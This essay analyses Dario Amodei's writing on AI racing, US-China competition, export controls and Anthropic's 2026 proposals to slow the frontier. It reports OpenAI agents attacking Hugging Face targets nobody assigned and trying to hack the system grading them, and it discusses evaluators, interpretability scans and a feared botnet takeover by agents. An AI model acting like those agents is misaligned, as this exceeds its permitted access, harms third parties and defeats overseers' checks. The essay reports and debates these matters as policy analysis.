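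Some of these are good reasons to revise a policy. A company that has promised something it may be unable to do will be tempted to interpret its tests generously, and it is better to change the promise openly. But if other companies adopt the new condition, nobody will have to pause in a close race, however dangerous the models are, because nobody will have a significant lead. Each company would be least willing to stop when it had the most to lose by stopping, which is also when competition would put the most pressure on safety.

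The change also weakens the best answer to Stewart. Amodei can reasonably ask governments to wait for more evidence than his own company does, provided that the company remains very cautious. But in early 2026 Anthropic made its own rule less strict and its precautions more conditional, while Amodei was still telling governments to wait for stronger evidence.

The essay probably didn't cause the new policy. Anthropic's leaders were responsible for both, and the company had made similar arguments before. The policy's October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to consider weaker safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. So the policy is good evidence that Anthropic acts on the competition argument, but almost no evidence about whether Amodei's readers do.

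It is also hard to tell how much of the change was due to the argument and how much to money. In a separate case, Hashim notes in Transformer that Amodei lets undemocratic countries with large data centres invest in Anthropic, although he worries that such countries could seize power. A company that believes it must stay at the frontier for everyone's sake can justify raising a great deal of money. But a company that used the argument only as an excuse would have had little reason to pause its own work later that year, when its policy no longer required it to.

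### What evidence is there of influence?

Researchers could test some of this by randomly assigning people to read Amodei's passage about authoritarian countries, his warnings about the danger, both, or an unrelated text, and then asking whether the United States should slow down if China agreed to do the same. With 1,000 people in each group, they would usually detect a difference of six or seven percentage points. Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this on his essays. Even a clear result would not show how the essays affect the few dozen officials and executives who matter more to the speed of AI than a thousand members of the public, because they are unlikely to volunteer.

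Without experiments, the best available evidence is what people in power say and do. In the week of the January essay, Britain's House of Lords debated superintelligence, and Lord Hunt and others asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that being "a global leader in the development and deployment of AI" would keep Britain safest. Her answer closely resembles Amodei's argument that democracies are safer if they lead in AI. But governments had plenty of reasons to say this before he wrote anything, and Transformer's report of the debate doesn't connect her answer with him.

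American officials mostly did the opposite of what Amodei asked on chips. At about the time he published the essay, Transformer reported that China had cleared three of its largest tech companies to buy more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell. The Trump administration also opposed a bill that would have given Congress more control over such sales. Some defenders of the sales argued that spreading American technology worldwide would help America "win". Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

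Both sides of this dispute wanted America to win, but they drew opposite conclusions about chips. Race language is therefore risky for Amodei to use, because readers can evidently use it to justify policies he considers disastrous. But the dispute also suggests that officials chose their policies for other reasons and used race language to justify them afterwards.

People close to the administration also had little reason to cite Amodei as an authority. In the same week, the Pentagon was reportedly in a dispute with Anthropic over a $200 million contract because the company didn't want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons targeting or domestic surveillance. Katie Miller, a former government adviser married to the senior Trump official Stephen Miller, attacked the company as "woke" after a co-founder professed his loyalty to classical liberal democracy.

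Much of the press and policy coverage treated the January essay as a warning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it Anthropic's warning to the world and began its list of dangers with massive job losses. Frazier's *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) assessed whether the essay's recommendations could guide state and federal regulation. Neither article presented the essay mainly as a call to develop AI faster.

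Stewart offered a similar view when Shapira asked him for the most favourable reading. He expected the essay's impact to come from its simplest message, that AI is serious and could end badly, and he agreed with that message. But he thought the public has to learn both that AI will be extremely powerful and that it could be extremely dangerous, and that convincing people only of the first can be risky. For example, an investor or a general who remembers only the country of geniuses has a reason to want one.

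The strongest argument against blaming the essays is that the race began before them. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and by the following year Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were responding to talk of a race. When Amodei published the first essay, ChatGPT had been out for almost two years and the largest technology companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on AI.

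This is a better defense of the essays than of Amodei, because the models he helped to build at OpenAI probably did far more to start the present race than anything he later wrote about it. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his time there. GPT-2's success had surprised colleagues who doubted that language models would lead to much, while the company's robotics team struggled with a mechanical hand that kept breaking. Amodei came to see scaling up language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI.

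Amodei's record on regulation counts in his favour. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and a similar New York law, and both passed. Mowshowitz gives the company some credit for this but calls its record mixed. In his view, Anthropic had called for minimal, carefully targeted intervention as an argument against bills that were already minimal, including SB 1047, an earlier Californian safety bill. Anthropic did ask for changes to SB 1047, but after legislators amended it, the company told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

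If the essays have made racing more acceptable, they have probably done so among people who would otherwise have been reluctant. People who already want to beat China don't need Amodei to persuade them. But a researcher who fears AI might find it easier to accept a job at a frontier developer after reading that others will build the technology regardless, especially if the writer shares her fear. A donor or a moderate legislator could be swayed in the same way. However, many of these people had known for years what Anthropic was doing, and Mowshowitz thinks its commitment to racing should already have been "priced in" to their opinion of the company.

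## Could his policy proposals buy time for alignment work?

Amodei wants a lead over China partly so that democracies have time to be careful. If his policies would make time for alignment research, and somebody would use it, then going fast now could be part of a plan to go more slowly later. Otherwise, the promise to be careful later mainly helps to justify going fast now.

### Spending a lead

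Amodei sketched the plan in January 2026, near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*. Democracies would slow autocracies down for a few years by denying them chips and the machines that make them. He expects only a few years because, as he explains in a footnote, the autocracies will eventually build their own chips. The delay would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully, while still moving fast enough to "comfortably beat" the autocracies. A common legal framework of industry standards and regulation would handle the race between companies within democracies.

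Amodei had made a similar proposal nine months earlier in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that could show whether a model tends to lie or seek power. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", combinations of artificial neurons that stand for a concept, in one medium-sized model. They suspected even a small model might contain a billion. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools.

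Amodei expected a reliable scan within 5–10 years, but he thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He believed that well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that using part of that lead to slow down could determine whether the scan worked in time. Without controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI together, which he thought would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". Although he had opened the essay by writing that people can't stop the bus but can steer it, he was describing a way to slow it down.

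The arithmetic is simple:

buffer = lead − margin kept

A country that is 7 months ahead and wants to stay 3 months ahead can delay by up to 4 months. With a lead of 3 years and a margin of 1 year, it can delay by up to 2 years. It could slow down instead of stopping work. At half speed, it would lose half a month of its lead every month, so in the first case it could work at that pace for 8 months, and powerful AI would still arrive 4 months later than otherwise.

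The answer depends largely on what "comfortably" means. Amodei came closest to giving a number in his early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, when he imagined using six months of a two-year lead, which would leave a margin of 18 months. If he always wants an 18-month margin, a 7-month lead provides no time for alignment work. If he would use a quarter of any lead, it provides less than two months.

### How far behind is China?

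When analysts say that China is some number of months behind, they usually mean that its best models match American models of that age. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one index. On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, used its own set of benchmarks in April 2026 and put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about 8 months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of 3 to 6 months in a technical paper quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months.

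Other measures capture the gap between the countries only indirectly. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of 4 months since January 2026. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies now keep their best models closed, so the best open model may not be the best Chinese model.

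Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, might have erased much of America's lead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a later evaluation by two government institutes, rated the model's hacking abilities significantly below those of the newest frontier models. The tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, though governments particularly fear that skill. A model can apparently be close to the frontier in general use but well behind it in a dangerous skill.

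Benchmark scores can also make the gap look smaller than it is. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But when the leaders already score above 80 out of 100, a better model has little room to pull ahead, so a small difference in points may represent many months of work.

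The same data can give different estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that open models were 4 months behind, and 8 points behind on its index. By its measurements, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, which would make 8 points worth almost 7 months. Eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than 8 months apart. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps. An analyst can compare a lagging model with the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all of them, and the choice changes the result.

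None of these figures is a forecast of how long China would need to match today's best American model. That depends on how fast both sides improve, and analysts disagree about the trend. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* found that open models took half as long with each generation of AI to match that generation's first closed model. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, thought the gap between the countries might be widening, because American companies use AI to develop their next models. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap to 9 months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

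If the United States insisted on keeping a margin of three months, these gaps would leave the following amounts to spend:

| Estimate | Gap in months | Buffer in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones, 2026 (a proxy) | 4 | 1 |
| Best Chinese models, late 2026 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | 5 |
| Possible gap under tighter restrictions | 9 | 6 |
| Anthropic's hope for 2028 | 12–24 | 9–21 |

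A cautious government could not safely plan around the average estimate of its lead. If its best estimate is 7 months but the true lead might be only 4, a government that must stay 3 months ahead can count on only 1 month for alignment work. So there is a lead, but at present much of the spare time it seems to provide may not exist, because the size of the lead is so uncertain.

### What chip controls have done

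The evidence that China is short of chips is strong. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit concerned about AI risk, reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. The Dutch and American governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China since 2019, and the United States has banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

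Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it notes that executives at leading Chinese AI companies have themselves complained about the shortage. The effect also shows in their budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu combined. Those two companies are also much smaller, however, and could not have afforded Anthropic's budget even without controls.

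However, American chips still reach China despite the controls. 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Some of the trade is legal. Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, for example, although Beijing has told AI companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI. The cards, normally used for gaming and design, fall just under the limits in the export rules.

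Smugglers also supply chips. One network relabeled Nvidia chips with a made-up brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. In a larger case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Both cases are far below the scale at which Amodei thought smuggling would become impractical.

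Renting is the main way Chinese companies get around the chip export rules. The rules stopped Nvidia from selling them its best chips, but they could still rent the same chips in other countries, mostly Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each engineer had packed a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending so much over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it. The restrictions the Commerce Department announced in November 2026 cover some rented chips, but it is too early to know how well they work.

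Enforcing export controls can make a difference. When the US threatened to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours, though some of the trade may have moved elsewhere.

Chips also don't fully explain the size of the gap. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind, twice the actual figure. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation, in which a company asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic claims that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap and helps Chinese companies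 as much as having four times as many chips would.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how large a lead the controls could create. If 16 times as much computing power is worth 13 months, and 4 times as much is worth 6.5, then each fourfold advantage adds about 6.5 months. In a world without distillation, that gives

lead in months ≈ 6.5 × log₄ k

where k is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Suppose China lost access to all American chips and k eventually rose to 50, the present ratio of production. The lead would be about 18 months. A study that Anthropic cites estimates that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with only about 11 times as much computing power as China, which would give a lead of 11 months. For a lead of three years, k would have to be more than 2,000.

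The formula is based on only two estimates, and the relationship could change if AI systems start doing most of the research. Still, the formula suggests that Anthropic's hope of 12 to 24 months is ambitious but not absurd, provided that governments stop nearly all the leaks and distillation. It also suggests that these measures could not produce the three-year lead in the earlier example.

Distillation also makes China's speed depend partly on America's, which works in favour of slowing down. Suppose that every month of American delay holds China up by a fraction f of a month. Then

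buffer = (lead − margin kept) / (1 − f)

If f is one half, a buffer of 4 months becomes 8, at least after Chinese companies have copied what is already available. Stopping distillation would widen the American lead but make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress, so some of the gain from a larger lead would be lost when the United States slowed down to use it.

### Would American companies slow down together?

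A company can't safely use a national lead to slow down on its own. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on Epoch AI's index on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 beat it 16 days later, on 16 April. If a developer is 7 months ahead of China but 16 days ahead of its nearest American rival, and is determined to stay first, it has a buffer of 16 days. Export controls make a slowdown safer for the country, but they don't lengthen that buffer. Only a rule or an agreement that covers every leading American developer makes slowing down safer for the companies.

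In the main text of his interpretability essay, Amodei suggested that democracies could use a lead in AI to slow down. But he admitted in a footnote that he was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democracies could do so, because AI is worth so much. He compared fighting the market to trying to stop a freight train with a toe, though he thought slowing down would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged.

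The common legal framework Amodei proposed in January 2026 is the right kind of answer, since a law can hold back every American company at once. But he didn't explain whether it would limit the speed of development or only set safety standards, which a company can meet while racing. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic later that year were too short to test whether a company would let a rival overtake it.

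### Who would decide to spend it?

Even with a large lead and a law that binds every company, a government could prefer to keep or extend its lead. In January 2025 Amodei himself imagined that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage, and a country that wants such an advantage has no reason to give up any of its lead.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper is closer to this way of thinking than to the buffer. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12–24 months ahead and the lead is growing. The paper repeats Amodei's argument that a close race makes companies and governments less careful, and it foresees "breathing room" in which democracies could set rules for AI. But it never proposes that they use any of the lead to develop AI more slowly. Anthropic describes the competition with China as having no finish line. If so, democracies may never feel that their lead has served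 its purpose and that they can slow down.

Zilan Qian, a scholar of Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, found the same difficulty in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she recalls several people telling her that the United States should first get further ahead and would then be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. The policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

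Qian thinks the worry about China is partly psychological, because people keep finding Chinese strengths that make any lead seem too small. One often cited is electricity, since China generates about twice as much as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and no amount of power makes up for missing chips. People also cite talent, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

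Some of these worries are reasonable. Anthropic argues that China could make up for weaker models by using them more widely in its economy and security services, and by selling them cheaply abroad. A country that leads in research but lags in adoption might be less secure than its lead suggests. However, a government that waits until it is ahead in everything before it slows down will probably never slow down, so the buffer won't give alignment researchers more time.

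One remedy would be for Congress to set the terms in advance, by choosing an official measure of the lead and requiring developers to slow down whenever it exceeds, say, six months. Legislators would debate the margin before anyone knew which company the rule would hurt. Agreeing on a measure would be hard because the present ones differ so much, and a future Congress could repeal the law. But the law would let voters and foreign governments check whether the promise to use a lead to slow down was being kept.

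### Testing before release

In June 2026 Amodei proposed rules that would bind companies directly, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government licenses and inspects. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter deployment". Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and to protect companies from political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

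His outline would slow releases, but it puts no limit on training. A company could send a finished model to the testers and start training its successor the same day. If the tests took three months, customers would have to wait, but AI capabilities would keep advancing. The delay might still give software companies valuable time to fix flaws that the model could exploit, but alignment researchers would gain little time before the next model.

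Blocking the sale of unsafe models could indirectly affect training. A company that can't sell a model has wasted the money it spent building it, so it has a reason to do more safety work beforehand and perhaps to put off a risky training run. The strength of that reason depends on how often the government blocks a model. If it almost never does, the tests will add some cost but barely change the pace of development.

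The comparison with aircraft is also flawed because an AI model can do harm before its developer releases it, while an aircraft that fails inspection stays on the ground, where it can't crash. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. A company could also use a blocked model internally to help build the next one, unless the law treats internal use as deployment. Amodei is aware of this risk, since he includes automated research among the dangers to test for, but a rule about public release would not contain it.

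Blocking a release could also help with the buffer, because Chinese companies can't distill a model they have no way to query. If American researchers could study a powerful model for several months while the public had no access to it, they would gain some time, and the American lead might even grow. This would hurt the developer commercially, because it would have paid for a product it couldn't sell.

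The proposal would also give the government some of what it would need for stronger measures later, such as experienced testers and a legal threshold based on compute. Amodei writes that AI may "perhaps relatively soon" resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments should lay the foundations for a faster response. This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that the January essay did nothing to prepare for a slowdown. But the government would still need new powers to limit training.

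### Are a few months or years enough?

People who think alignment is very hard see little value in a buffer of this size. Scher and colleagues, for instance, want a halt that could last for decades. Amodei's own forecasts give this view some support. In April 2025 he expected a reliable scan of AI models between 2030 and 2035, and powerful AI possibly in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan would arrive three to nine years after powerful AI. A four-month delay would hardly matter, and a two-year delay, about the most he asked for in September 2026, would still leave the scan at least a year late.

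A working scan would not align a model, either. In Amodei's medical comparison, the scan diagnoses the disease, but the doctor still needs a drug to treat it. Anthropic's more hopeful target was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. If researchers are close to meeting it, a few extra months could be decisive.

Amodei answers that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes it more likely that powerful AI will go well. Suppose the remaining alignment work could take anything from zero to ten years, with every length equally likely, and powerful AI will arrive in two years. Researchers then have a 20% chance of finishing in time. A delay of four months raises it to about 23%, and a delay of two years raises it to 40%. If failure could mean human extinction, even three percentage points would be a large benefit from a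 four-month delay. But someone who is sure the work will take at least 20 years would expect no benefit from either delay.

Amodei's best reply to the pessimists is that extra time is more useful shortly before powerful AI arrives, because researchers could then study systems much like the ones they need to control and use AI to do a large part of the work. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's development of its next models. If AI made alignment researchers five times as productive, they could do 20 months of work at the old rate during a four-month delay. However, the same tools would speed up capabilities research by as much, so a developer would gain from them only if it moved people and chips from capabilities to alignment research. Researchers would also be relying on AI systems they had not yet shown to be trustworthy to learn how to make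 AI systems trustworthy, so a sceptic can fairly ask who would check the results.

If the last months before powerful AI are the most valuable for alignment work, a developer should save its lead until then, and going fast today is consistent with caring about alignment. But the lead may not last that long. Rivals can copy or steal models, and Amodei expects the effect of chip controls to last only a few years. A company or a president would also find it hardest to slow down in those last months, because losing first place would seem most damaging then. Until then, a developer that is saving its lead behaves just like one that never intends to slow down. Outsiders could begin to tell them apart if each developer published, well in advance, what would make it slow down and how many months of its lead it was prepared to give up.

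## Do Amodei's 2026 calls to slow the frontier answer the charge?

On 12 September 2026, less than eight months after he called substantially slowing AI untenable, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had written that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In September he still thought nobody could stop AI, but he treated its speed as something people choose. Whether this answers his critics depends on how much of his original argument he gave up and on what Anthropic did next.

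### The option to slow down

Anthropic's position began to change in June, when its in-house institute published *When AI builds itself*, which argued for having the option to slow AI development. The company also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did too. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer repeats an earlier verdict that the pledge "never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Anthropic said it attached such conditions because a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacks. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, relays this explanation in his commentary on the September essay.

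In July, AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the tools to pace AI development were lacking, and asked the US government to back an international effort to create them. This was an advance on the January essay, in which Amodei had cited much the same lack, that of an enforcement mechanism, as a reason why no slowdown could work.

But someone who signed the letter could train a larger model the next day without breaking any promise. A plan to coordinate first and slow down afterwards permits racing until the companies agree, and if agreement must be unanimous, it is likely that at least one will hold out. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an independent 70% chance of agreeing to slow down. The chance that all four agree is only 24%, while the chance that at least three agree is 65%. A company that wanted its condition to be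 met would therefore ask for less than unanimity, or slow down a little first to show that it was serious.

### Why he changed his mind

Amodei gives two reasons for going further in September. He writes that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results.

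His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned to them and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

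Both reasons fit the test Amodei set in January, that stronger action should wait for stronger evidence of concrete danger, so he can fairly claim to have followed his own rule. The attack was new evidence. The speed-up partly continued a trend he had already described, since he wrote then that AI was substantially accelerating Anthropic's work.

He also explains why he didn't support a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks researchers could have done little with the extra time. Studying alignment in those models, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if slowing down gave researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical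 levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

The comparison with bacteria is persuasive about laboratory research, but governments could also have used the time. They didn't need a capable model to start preparing for a slowdown in 2023, and if they had started then, the employees might not have found the tools missing in July 2026.

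### Three steps, one of them a commitment

The September plan has three steps, which Amodei says people need not take strictly in order.

The first is for each frontier developer to embed outside evaluators, giving them lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators might come from METR, one of the groups that reviewed OpenAI's systems. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did.

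The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Rivals who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to protect them legally. In a passage that The Indian Express quotes, he says that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while lawmakers do their part.

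In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

An embedded evaluator doesn't slow AI development. Amodei's reason for starting with one is that nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it. At least within one company, an evaluator provides that check, which the employees' letter said was missing. But the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone in September was to let evaluators observe it, and any slowdown still depended on others.

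### How much slower?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China could pull ahead, and Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that this would be gravely dangerous.

That is closer to his January position than it sounds. In January he allowed "a slight moderation" that would use up some of the lead, and in September one that might use up all of it. His November essay said American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to his proposals. So even if democracies used up their entire lead, they would gain at most a year, the bottom of the range he hoped for. He doesn't want to use up all of it, since he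 promises that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

The missing months would have to come from Chinese developers slowing down, either by agreement or because they had fewer chips and less to copy. Amodei therefore asks for tighter restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against distillation. In November he wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

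Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, describing the September essay as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's year or two depends partly on Chinese cooperation, and he is asking for it while trying to weaken China's position. He might reply that he has never hidden his wish to keep China behind, but he would still need its cooperation.

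However, the slowdown he wants wouldn't have to feel slow. METR spent 11 weeks examining AI development inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. If critical capabilities are T years away at the new speed, they would be 1.9T years away at the old one. The difference, 0.9T, is one to two years if T is between about 1.1 and 2.2. So the industry could gain the extra time Amodei wants by returning to its speed before October 2025, when hardly anyone thought AI was moving slowly. This calculation assumes that progress wouldn't have accelerated further. If it would have, the gain would be larger.

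Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger from China more than he demonstrates it. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, since a better model can't produce drones without minerals, factories and engineers. He also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control everywhere except in China, where it becomes an obedient weapon. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei first says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks. A better objection is to Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" those same risks, since he wrote the essay partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

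### What remains of the argument for racing

Of the four steps in the argument critics attribute to Amodei, the one he has changed most is about pausing. He has hardly changed the one about China.

Amodei keeps the first step, the basic inevitability claim. He wrote in September that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", so he still expects others to build it. But he no longer writes as if nobody could control the pace. In November, he rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. He has therefore softened the claim that powerful AI will arrive soon whatever anyone does, which is the part of the inevitability claim that racing depends on.

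Amodei keeps the second step, that China will lead if democracies don't. If anything, he now relies on it more, because the lead over China determines how much he would slow down.

The third step was that no pause can hold. In January he said this of "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI. In November he said it only of "stopping or pausing", which he called "infeasible and undesirable". So he has kept the claim about pausing but, at least in practice, withdrawn the one about slowing.

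Amodei calls a pause "undesirable" as well as "infeasible", and gives three reasons against it: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first concerns a race. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, takes "infeasible" to mean a pause by America or Anthropic without China, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he would, his opposition depends on China and could end with a treaty. Otherwise, the inevitability of the race matters less to his position than critics have assumed, and the argument is about whether developers can make AI safe. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes they can, or of how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

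Amodei now admits a drawback to the fourth step, that a careful company should keep up with its rivals. He writes that the Race to the Top works better for a leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thereby concedes much of what Mowshowitz had said about a careful company adding to the race. But he thinks Anthropic's record, including the times it gave up revenue or much of its commercial lead, shows that the strategy has worked overall, and he doesn't conclude that the company should fall behind.

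### How rivals and critics responded

The heads of rival companies mostly agreed with him. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected their replies. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction "correct" but said the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, posted "Dario is right". Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but also wanted to "accelerate and spread" AI's benefits.

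Altman, unlike Amodei, saw no need for companies to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they began to give the public confidence in their safety. If he is right, the legal obstacles to the second step justify less delay than Amodei's plan suggests.

Others thought Anthropic was looking after itself. The investor David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, asked why companies that feared superintelligence needed a law to stop them from building it, and told them to agree among themselves not to. But antitrust law makes such an agreement between rivals risky, and, as Anthropic had said, one company stopping alone mostly changes who is in front. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". The market leaders would gain if the rules kept out newcomers, but whether they did would depend on how they were written.

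Commentators also disagreed about whether Amodei had really changed his position. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) called the essay "a real reversal". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objected that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf believes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. His summary of the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), adds that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish banks severely, whereas METR can't punish anyone.

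Amodei's November essay partly meets that objection. In a line that thezvi quotes, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he would require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. This closes the largest gap in his June proposal, which would have let a company use a blocked model to build the next one. He also wants the law to require testing and embedded evaluators, to impose a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and to govern the pace of the frontier more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He wants federal law to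 be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz quotes him, so that states could go further.

Mowshowitz, who had criticized the January essay for affirming a commitment to racing, supports much of this. He praises the commitment to evaluators and agrees that states should remain free to pass stricter laws. But he still thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, and he doubts that operational care and moderate caution are enough to make it safe.

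### What Anthropic and its rivals did

By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz says the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because developers have trade secrets to protect and don't give evaluators everything an employee can see.

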